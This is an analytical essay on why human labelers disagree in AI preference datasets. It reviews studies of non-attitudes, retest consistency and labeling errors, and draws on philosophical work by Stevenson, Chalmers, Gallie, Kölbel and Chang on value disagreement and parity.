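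Without context, the judges agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Malaviya and colleagues report the share of votes that match the most common choice. Three people flipping coins between two answers would average 75% on this measure, since at least two of them always match. If each also called a tie a tenth of the time, the average would be about 69%. Context raised agreement modestly above chance, but some of the added agreement was that neither answer was better. In one of the three model pairs, the share of clear majorities that favored a tie rose from 4% to 20% when judges had context.

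This suggests that two answers may be about equally good, a cause missing from the list of ten. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when the systems compared were similar in quality, and substantially more when the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Models ranked next to each other are likely to produce many near-ties, and knowing about the user's blood pressure will not always show which answer is better.

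Context can even increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), Chen and Zhang asked labelers to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. A wide range means that the labeler is unsure, and ranges that don't overlap mean that labelers disagree. Labelers rated how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. The context was a sentence using each word, or the comment that came before. Among the tenth of items with the widest ranges, context narrowed the ranges by 21% for words and 26% for comments. Over all items, though, it increased disagreement by 2% and 4%, respectively. Each task had only 50 items, so the reductions in range width rest on about five items each, and extreme cases tend to look milder when measured again, even without context. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a labeler who knows more can become surer of a view that others don't share.

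### The same question in language inference

Researchers had met this problem earlier in natural language inference, where labelers decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, a speaker says a place isn't large enough and that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three of five labelers said this implies that the place doesn't hold many people, and the other two said it contradicts that.

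Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the causes of such splits into ten categories, as Zhang and colleagues later did for preferences. The categories fall into three groups: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and habits of the labelers. The most common cause in their first 400 items was an inference that is likely but not certain, such as concluding that a man who nods agrees. It was the only cause in 29% of the items to which they could assign a cause. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, experts assigned the causes by reading, and two of them agreed about as well, at 0.69 on the measure that credits partial matches.

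Their study improves on the one on preferences because most items had 100 judgments each and the sample included items on which people turned out to agree. A possible cause of disagreement often had little effect. In 22 of the 124 items that hinged on the meaning of a word, at least 80 of the 100 labelers gave the same answer. But labelers did agree more on the 11 items where the researchers could find no reason to disagree. The most popular answer averaged 84 votes on those items, compared with 58 to 68 for the various categories of cause. A similar check on MultiPref would show how much of the disagreement verbosity explains.

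Other studies of sentence meaning also give ambiguity a large role. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual workers could recognize when a sentence was ambiguous, and that ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people connect neighboring sentences, inherent ambiguity accounted for 31% of the differences among three workers, who saw only a sentence or two of the surrounding text and had to imagine the rest.

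Supplying the missing context may not reduce disagreement, however. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed people either two single words, the sentences containing them, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain part of the increase. But random carelessness should scatter the ratings, and they also clustered around separate answers more often with sentences or paragraphs than with single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people rely on a shared default reading when they know little, and that more text gives them more to interpret differently. If so, disagreement that remains after adding context could still come from ambiguity, and the modest gains in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment don't show that the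 remaining disagreement was about taste or values.

Language inference also leaves little room for values, so a taxonomy based on it was very unlikely to identify them as the main cause of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labeler disagreement, reports that an earlier study of offensive language found subjectivity to be the dominant source. General preference data includes both kinds of task. Developers would have to look at a dataset's prompts before interpreting its splits, since a proportion measured on recipes and hot pots may not hold for requests about self-harm.

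## The case that many close comparisons record no settled preference

Explaining a split by values, taste or ambiguity assumes that each labeler preferred one of the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labelers may have had no preference. Such a labeler picks an answer because the form requires one, and might pick the other a week later. If most splits on close pairs arise this way, most of them aren't value disputes. Replacing the labelers wouldn't help much, because the same person can produce either label.

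The idea comes from research on opinion surveys. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse proposed that some people had a real opinion that never changed, while everyone else picked a side at random each time. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes. If Converse was right, about half of the people who guess should switch sides between two interviews. And since only guessers switch, anyone who switched between the first two interviews should give a third answer unrelated to their second. Answers to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business fit this prediction well.

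Other people care about a question but have no answer ready. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. That would explain why someone can choose A over B and then give B the higher score. On the pet question, a labeler might think first of the user's request and choose the list of methods, but on another day think first of the animal and choose the refusal. A constructed preference reflects something of what matters to a person, but it may change when the question is reworded.

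Labelers can also have stable preferences but interpret the question differently. Asked which answer is more helpful, one person may look for information, another for emotional support and another for steps to follow. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because each person would choose the same answer again. The remedy is to clarify the labeling instruction. A developer who mistakes this ambiguity for a clash of values might personalize the system when a clearer question would have been enough.

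### Scoring the same thing twice

To find out how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM and PluriHarms who had rated nearly the same item more than once. They used a language model to find similar prompts, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (36%) were in PluriHarms.

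Neither figure measures only unstable preferences. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, people scored different text and may have had good reason to score it differently.

PluriHarms participants rated how harmful prompts are, and all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, one prompt is meant to be more harmful, for example because it asks for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Rating that prompt 20 points higher is sensible but still counts toward the 240. Ghafouri and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included only gaps above 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps above 15 points in the wrong direction, and found 78 observations, or 12%.

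One labeler gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But people on average scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so its wording may have seemed more dangerous to many of them. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The clearest cases are 44 from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified each case.

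| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 |

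All 44 cases were sampled because their scores differed, so the 57% does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends heavily on content. Ghafouri and colleagues generally called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about it, and they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges this way. Only four cases concerned values, and of those, three were constructed preferences and none was a non-attitude. This is thin support for the paper's claim that these failures are common in value judgments.

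The swings in scores for greetings may also come from how PRISM collected them. Participants scored several answers side by side, so someone might give a plain greeting 100 next to a clumsy one and 10 next to a warmer one. That person's score for the plain greeting depends on the alternatives, but their preference between any two greetings could still be stable.

### Removing the inconsistent labelers

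Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the labels that a developer would end up with. For each PluriHarms labeler and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that labeler's ratings drawn at random

A value near 1 means the labeler's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The more consistent half of the labelers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers also drew five labelers at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the cutoff. They report that filtering out the inconsistent labelers flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

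It is unclear how the paper arrived at 18.6%. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of the labelers votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, so the figure may combine the two. Some flips would also occur by chance, since five votes on a closely divided prompt can easily go either way. Removing a random half of the labelers would show how many to expect, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

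The inconsistency measure may also reflect stable differences in how labelers judge harm. A strict labeler who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm looks consistent, while one who gives a low score to a question about avoiding the risks and a high score to a request without that purpose looks inconsistent. This could explain why the "consistent" labelers were stricter. If so, filtering out inconsistent labelers to clean the data would remove people with a more permissive view of harm, and the developer would be taking a side in a value disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

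### Choosing again after three days

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to ordinary preference data, because participants chose between two answers. The prompts came from their own ChatGPT histories, and only one of the answers drew on personal information about them. When ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better".

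Someone flipping a coin would repeat a choice half the time, or a little less often if they sometimes chose "about the same", which the form allowed. About a third of the choices did not repeat, even though two conditions favored stable choices. People were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

With only 29 slight preferences, their true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, so they might be pure guesses. The range for strong preferences is about 60% to 84%. The ranges overlap, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. Both ranges are probably too narrow, since the same ten people made all the choices. The retest is therefore fairly good evidence that strong preferences are better than guesses, but only weak evidence that slight ones are less stable.

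The retest also covers only one kind of close comparison, where the participant reports a weak preference. Each participant judged personal pairs that nobody else saw, so there is no vote margin. The retest therefore can't show whether the pairs that divide a group are ones on which individuals waver or ones on which everyone is certain.

Converse's model doesn't explain the results well. If only guessers fail to repeat a choice, up to half of the "much better" choices would have been guesses, which is hard to believe of people who had just expressed a strong preference. More likely, many of them leaned one way and were swayed by whatever they noticed that day, as Slovic's account would predict.

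*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify it. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants didn't point out the switch in 91% of these 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

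Wu's result doesn't prove that people had no preference. They may have forgotten which text they chose, or not wanted to complain, and some wrote justifications that matched their original choice. Wu didn't ask them to choose again. The result casts more doubt on the reasons labelers give, because people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. That doubt applies to the justifications NVIDIA's labelers wrote for every choice and to the psychiatrists' explanations of their ratings in later interviews.

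Unstable labels may do more harm on some pairs than on others. Wu trained reward models of two sizes with 30% of the labels reversed. When Wu reversed the pairs with the narrowest model margins, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins lowered that figure to 23%. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Labelers who guess because they have no settled preference would get only about half of them backwards, so they should do less damage.

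### When both answers will do

A labeler may have a settled view that both answers are fine, but if the form has no tie option, they must record a preference anyway. In the memory study, people could choose "about the same", and they did so in 18% of the judgments that passed quality checks, even though the pairs had been selected for their differences.

*Hidden Consensus* describes an experiment that removed the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local life, such as one on whether a private company should use Malay. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. On 23 prompts, several answers were acceptable to all three people. A developer who kept only the most popular answer would have discarded others that most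 people accepted.

The 79% and 21% totals are not evidence that participants agree on which answers are acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had scattered those acceptances at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers, and about 18% would have had several unanimously approved ones, close to the actual 21%. The experiment does show that people readily accept more than one answer.

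People can also accept two answers and still strongly prefer one. Nobody in the study chose between the answers, so it can't show how often a forced choice would have been arbitrary. A more direct test would ask people to choose and also to say whether the answer they rejected was acceptable. If it usually was, the developer would lose little by picking either one, however evenly the votes split.

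### Plain mistakes

Some splits arise because a labeler misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such errors from legitimate variation by letting labelers correct themselves. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences for a language inference task, marking whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each made sense.

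The four labelers rejected 11% of their own explanations. On 188 of the 500 items (38%), at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it. In one item, newspaper inserts cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and a labeler had concluded that they can cost as much as $5. All four rejected that explanation, including the person who wrote it. Removing labels that the people who gave them no longer supported raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item, down from about 1.8.

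Some rejected labels were not mistakes in the ordinary sense. On the same item, another labeler called the $5 claim a contradiction and later withdrew that label, although two of the other three people found the explanation reasonable. Everyone had read the others' explanations by then, so this labeler may have been persuaded. The items also came from a collection chosen for disagreement, and people can probably recognize a faulty inference more easily than a faulty preference.

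*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpfulness and harm. An algorithm flagged 450 suspicious pairs, and an AI judge confirmed 191 of them as labeling errors. The number fell to 38 when judges from three different companies had to agree. The audit would miss errors among the unflagged pairs, and some of the 191 may be differences of taste between the judge and the original labeler.

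### Better statistics or more attentive labelers

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that reward models already allow for noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who would choose A three times out of four has a weak preference, equivalent to a score gap of about 1.1. Developers can add terms for how reliable each labeler is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this often handles constructed preferences well, but reply that it doesn't separate weak preferences from guesses, or from choices that depend on wording or the order of the answers. If half the labelers always choose A and the other half guess, A also gets three votes in four. A developer should drop the guesses but keep the weak preferences, and no single noise term can do both.

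In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) applied a richer model to the VariErr data, with separate terms for items, labelers and rounds of the study. Differences between items mattered most when they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, but nearly all the measurable variation was between labelers when they defined it as a labeler rejecting their own earlier label. These estimates are rough because there were only four labelers, but they suggest stable personal tendencies as well as random slips.

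This partly supports the objection, since a better model did find structure in the disagreement. But the model needed labelers to come back and judge their own earlier labels, which most preference datasets don't include. Going back to the same people matters because repeated choices identify the persistent part of disagreement, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*.

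A simpler objection is that inconsistent labelers weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that it varies with content and wording. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance. This evidence rules out a few careless people as the whole explanation, but brief lapses by usually careful people may still explain some of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 47 points given to a response that only repeated the prompt to inattention.

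Developers could measure how often their own labelers reverse their choices at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeler 5% to 8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one person, since someone who is consistent 70% of the time could easily score 50% or 90%. Across all labelers, though, the 500 repeats would show the overall reversal rate and whether it is higher on the pairs that divide the group.

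## What makes a disagreement one of values

A labeler who judges the pet pair the same way twice, a month apart, probably wasn't guessing. But they may have assumed both times that the user was writing a novel, or held the same false belief about dogs. The definition of a value disagreement rules out both cases by requiring that labelers interpret the request the same way and agree on the facts. Philosophers have worked on similar tests since at least the 1930s, and their work also shows where this definition has problems.

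### Beliefs and attitudes

The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two labelers disagree in belief if one thinks that smacking a dog makes it aggressive and the other doesn't. They disagree in attitude if one is against smacking dogs and the other isn't, whatever they believe about its effects.

Stevenson thought that ethical arguments usually involve disagreement in both beliefs and attitudes but that attitudes matter more, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, a student guide to one of his essays. Attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant, and an argument ends only when the attitudes no longer conflict. Science can normally settle disagreements about beliefs, which often brings attitudes closer together. But people who agree on every fact may still have opposing attitudes toward the same thing.

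Which facts matter to labelers depends on their values, and this complicates any plan to settle the facts before counting votes. A study of how quickly smacked dogs learn is irrelevant to a labeler who objects to hurting an animal for any purpose, but a labeler who accepts some pain for the sake of safety might change their vote after reading it. Whoever writes the fact sheet has to choose which facts to include, and that choice depends on what the writer thinks matters.

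The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that moral problems can also be personal, when one person is uncertain about a moral issue. A labeler who is torn over the pet question has this kind of problem, so unstable answers don't show that a question has nothing to do with values.

### Barring the disputed word

People can also seem to disagree because they use a word differently. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about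 where the man and the squirrel went.

To detect such disputes, he proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Forbid the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. Roughly, it is part of the argument if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question.
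3. If they find one, the dispute has some substance. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet". But if people who argue over free will stop using that term, they may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for actions that the laws of nature determined.

Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it as well as on the sentence in dispute. Four labelers form six pairs, and each pair could disagree for a different reason, so looking for a single cause of a split can be misleading. Chalmers also points out that agreement can be merely verbal. Four labelers who all call an answer "safe" might mean different things by the word, and their unanimous vote would hide this.

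The method has trouble with basic moral words. Suppose one person thinks an act is right if it fulfills certain duties, and another thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. They can replace "right" with two new words, one for each definition, and agree about which acts each word covers. They still disagree about what people ought to do, but "ought" is close in meaning to "right". If they stop using "ought" too, they can no longer state their disagreement.

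By the rule above, the dispute would count as verbal. Chalmers thinks it isn't, and that the two people just have no other words left to express their disagreement. He calls such disputes "bedrock". Someone therefore has to judge when to stop barring words, and Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who deny that some concepts are more basic than others. His method can be useful for a word like "discipline", but is much less useful for "wrong".

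### Disputes about what a word should cover

Some words cause endless disputes even though nobody is confused about them. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives art and democracy as examples, and explains the idea with an imaginary sport similar to skittles that has no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters insist theirs are the true champions.

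Gallie listed five features of such concepts. The word expresses approval of an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts in different orders. What counts as achieving it can change unpredictably with circumstances. And each side knows that others contest its use of the word. Gallie added two conditions to answer the objection that the teams are playing different games without realizing it: all sides take their idea of good play from an example they all respect, such as a great team of the past, and their rivalry plausibly helps keep that way of playing at its best.

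"Helpful" and "harmless", which developers often use to describe good answers, seem to have most of these features. So does "good care", which the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about. A developer could make the psychiatrists agree on a reading of "good care" before they rated anything, but choosing the reading would mean choosing between their values.

The definition of value disagreement requires a shared reading, so it works badly when different readings can themselves be part of the value disagreement. It helps to ask what would make a labeler give up their reading. A labeler who thought the user was a novelist will normally accept a correction, so that disagreement was due to ambiguity. A psychiatrist who is told to ignore whether a patient will seek help may think the instruction is wrong, and in that case the different readings are part of a value disagreement.

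In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain how an argument about a word can be worth having. Two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste a chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree on what it tastes like, but cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so Oscar and Callie are in effect arguing about whether to add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word in competing ways to influence how others use it.

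Plunkett and Sundell hold that people disagree whenever they accept things that can't be jointly satisfied, even if they never speak to each other. Labelers can therefore disagree even though most never meet and they rarely get to negotiate. Two labelers might agree about what a chatbot's reply says and what effects it will have, yet disagree about whether to mark it "unsafe", because they know that developers will train the system to avoid replies with that label. Barring the word might seem to end the dispute, but the system's behavior would still depend on its outcome.

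Chalmers writes that calling an act "torture" can greatly change people's attitudes to it, so it matters what the word covers. The practical solution is to ask labelers directly whether the system should give the reply. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiations, which are disputes over how to use a word, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right for labeling too, since two people might argue over what counts as "concise" only because they want their labels to be consistent.

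### Whether taste is different

The definition also includes matters of taste, such as how long the answer about necklaces should be. Distinguishing the necklace question from the pet question requires a further criterion that separates taste from value.

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Many people would say that disagreements about taste are like this. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity thinks he isn't, and both have looked carefully at plenty of paintings. But a short proof suggests that such cases are impossible. Either Matisse is better or he isn't, so one of them believes something untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake.

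Kölbel argues that people distinguish between thinking an artist is better and preferring that artist. Someone who preferred Matisse on Monday may look at more paintings and decide on Wednesday that Matisse isn't better after all. They now think Monday's opinion about Matisse was false, but it is still true that they preferred him on Monday. Kölbel therefore objects to the proposal that Olivia and Felicity are only reporting their own preferences and don't really disagree.

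Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a person's perspective, so that a mistake means believing something untrue from one's own perspective. People's perspectives can differ on whether chocolate ice cream is delicious, but they have to agree on how many chairs are in a room.

This doesn't by itself separate taste from morality, because Kölbel lists moral value among the topics on which faultless disagreement might be possible. The paper *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people who believe in objective moral truths can accept the idea, if "faultless" describes how people arrived at their beliefs. Two people could then both reason well even though one of them has a false belief.

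A more practical difference is whether people think a disagreement means someone is mistaken. Kölbel observes that when two people get different counts of the people in a room, they assume that someone has made a mistake and that it makes sense to check. They don't assume this when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Developers could ask labelers whether a person who chose the other answer would be making a mistake. Someone who likes short answers would probably say no, and someone who objects to hitting dogs would probably say yes. The answers would show only how labelers see their own choices, but asking could be a reasonable way to sort pairs.

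Whether a disagreement is one of values also depends on who bears the consequences. A user who likes detail can have a long answer without affecting anyone else, but a dog is subject to its owner's preferences.

### Options on a par

Even a single person with clear values may be unable to say which of two options is better. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She also compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving, and a duty to keep promises with a duty to avoid causing unnecessary pain. People usually assume that one option must be better than the other, worse, or equally good. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, that the two are "on a par".

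Her best-known argument involves a small improvement. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post on the subject, sets it out in steps that come to this:

1. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
2. Imagine a slightly more creative Mozart, called Mozart+. He is more creative than Mozart.
3. Mozart+ is still not more creative than Michelangelo.
4. So Mozart was not more creative than Michelangelo, less creative, or equally creative.

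The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equals must also be better than the other. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, Mozart+ would be more creative than Michelangelo, which contradicts step 3.

The argument so far allows that Mozart and Michelangelo can't be compared at all. To rule that out, Chang adds a very bad composer, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo and so can be compared with him. She then imagines Talentlessi improving in small steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Mozart. If no such step can make two comparable people incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Critics reply that this assumes much of what Chang needs to prove. Others think that "more creative" is too vague to give a definite answer in such cases.

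Parity is easy to confuse with several other reasons why a labeler might hesitate:

- **Ambiguity.** The labeler doesn't know which question to answer, and can choose once somebody clarifies it. If two answers are on a par, the labeler still can't say which is better after the question is clear.
- **Indifference.** The labeler finds the answers equally good, so correcting a clumsy sentence in one should be enough to make it the better one. If they are on a par, a correction that small may not help.
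- **Ignorance.** One answer is better, but the labeler doesn't know which. More information would settle the matter.

Ignorance is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it too can remain after a small improvement. Someone who doesn't know which of two boxes holds more money still won't know after a dollar is added to one. The argument therefore works only if people can be confident that neither artist was more creative, which takes more than being unable to decide. Chang rejects ignorance as the explanation of hard choices, but skeptics can accept every intuition about Mozart+ and still suspect that one artist was slightly more creative.

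Labelers who have to choose between two answers that are on a par may split about evenly, so a pair can be contested without any clash of values.

Parity would also be a problem for reward models. Suppose labelers choose between answers A and B at random, and developers then improve A slightly to make A+. Labelers choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but still choose at random between A+ and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even split between A and B means they have equal scores, and the 95% means A+ scores about 2.9 points higher than A. The model then predicts that A+ beats B 95% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. No set of three scores can fit all these choices. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that representing value by intervals can't capture parity either.

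### The pet question, step by step

To apply the tests to the pet question, suppose that five of ten labelers prefer the refusal and the other five prefer the list of ways to physically discipline a pet. The votes and facts in this example are invented.

| Step | What changes | Refusal–list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 5–5 |
| Fix the reading | One person who thought the user was writing a novel switches to the refusal | 6–4 |
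| Fix the facts | One person who had objected only because of possible injury switches to the list | 5–5 |
| Bar the word "discipline" | Two people who had only painless methods in mind switch to the refusal | 7–3 |

To make sure the labelers all interpret the question the same way, the developer explains that the user wants to try a method on his own dog this week, and that they should choose the answer an assistant ought to give him. To settle the facts, the developer tells them to assume that a light smack causes brief pain but no lasting injury, and stops bad behavior slightly sooner than rewards would. The vote is then five to five again, although two people have changed their minds. The vote margin alone would not show that the explanations had any effect.

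Without the word "discipline", labelers have to distinguish between guiding a dog by its collar, which doesn't hurt, and smacking it, which does. Suppose all ten accept guiding. The original refusal says that physical discipline is unacceptable, which they all think is false if the term includes guiding. The developer therefore has to rewrite the answers so that one explains how to smack a dog and the other declines to. The final seven-to-three vote is about this new pair. It helps explain the original split, but it doesn't correct the label on the original answers.

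Three people still prefer the answer that explains smacking. Two of them think an owner may cause a dog brief pain to train it. The third thinks this is wrong, but that an assistant should answer an adult's question anyway. If the other seven all object to smacking, the labelers are split eight to two on how to treat dogs, and those eight are split seven to one on what an assistant should do. The seven-to-three vote combines these two value disagreements, and a developer who wanted to resolve them would have to ask about each separately.

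The labelers seem to have reached what Chalmers calls bedrock, so forbidding more words probably wouldn't help. They could replace "may" with a claim about how much a dog's pain counts against its owner's convenience, but that would still be a moral claim.

### What realists and anti-realists would conclude

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist would conclude that either the two people who accept smacking or the eight who object to it are mistaken, even if nobody can find out which.

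Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Emotivists such as Stevenson think that moral words express approval or disapproval, much as "Hooray!" does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, the labelers have conflicting attitudes, and none of them needs to be wrong about anything. If Kölbel's relativism extends to moral questions, both groups could be right from their own perspectives.

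The split itself is poor evidence for choosing between these views. Björnsson writes in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* that variation in people's ethical judgments causes problems both for theories that treat moral judgments as beliefs and for theories that don't.

None of these views settles how a developer should train on the pair. A realist still has to find out who is right, and the votes of ten hired labelers are weak evidence of that. Even a realist who was certain might think that a company shouldn't impose its moral views on millions of users. An emotivist who disapproves of smacking dogs can consistently want every assistant to refuse, since emotivism doesn't require neutrality. A relativist might like to give each user the answer that is right from that user's perspective, but this wouldn't protect the dog from being smacked.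 To reach a decision, each of them also needs a view about who may decide for whom, and people disagree about that too.

Gallie thought people who recognize a concept as essentially contested should treat rival uses of it as a lasting source of useful criticism. He also worried that some would give up on persuasion and try to eliminate their opponents. If he was right about the benefits, developers have a reason to record how the minority voted and why, even when the system can give only one answer.

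## What labels can and cannot reveal about the source of a split

Barring a disputed word or settling the facts requires going back to question the labelers. Most preference datasets contain only the labelers' choices, usually one per person for each pair, and developers would like to use those to learn the source of a split. Saravanan and colleagues worked out that one forced choice per person shows which way a group leans, but not why its members differ. In their analysis, asking the same people twice and letting them abstain each add some information, but doing both still doesn't show whether a split comes from a clash of values or an unclear question.

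### One choice per person

Suppose a labeler were asked about the same pair many times, with no memory of earlier choices. Each time they might prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference, perhaps because the answers seem equally good or impossible to compare. The labeler's lean is the share of times they prefer A minus the share of times they prefer B. A labeler who always prefers A has a lean of +1, one who prefers A three times in four and B otherwise has a lean of +0.5, and one who never has a preference has a lean of 0.

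Three numbers then describe a group of labelers:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of their leans.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of their leans. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The share with no binary preference, α, is how often, on average, a labeler prefers neither answer.

A form that requires a choice hides the last of these. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference pick by flipping a fair coin. The chance that a randomly chosen labeler picks A is then

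P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so we can infer from a 60–40 vote that μ is 0.2, but not what τ or α is. This is consistent with the view of Pukdee and colleagues that comparison data encode only how likely one answer is to beat another, whatever process produced the choices.

An evenly split vote can come from three very different groups.

| Group | μ | τ | α | Two people differ | One person differs when asked twice |
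|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The three groups call for different responses. If everyone wavers, a developer can average the votes and treat the answers as about tied. If there are two firm camps, the developer might give different users different answers. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a better question or leave the pair out. Collecting more single votes doesn't help distinguish the groups, because all three produce the same 50–50 pattern at any sample size. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test using only these votes to distinguish two such groups must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

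A more lopsided vote narrows the possible range of α and τ, because α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². At 60–40, up to 80% of labelers could have no preference, with the other 20% all choosing A. At 90–10, at most 20% could lack a preference, and τ can't exceed 0.36. The vote margin therefore limits the possible explanations for a split most when labelers nearly all agree.

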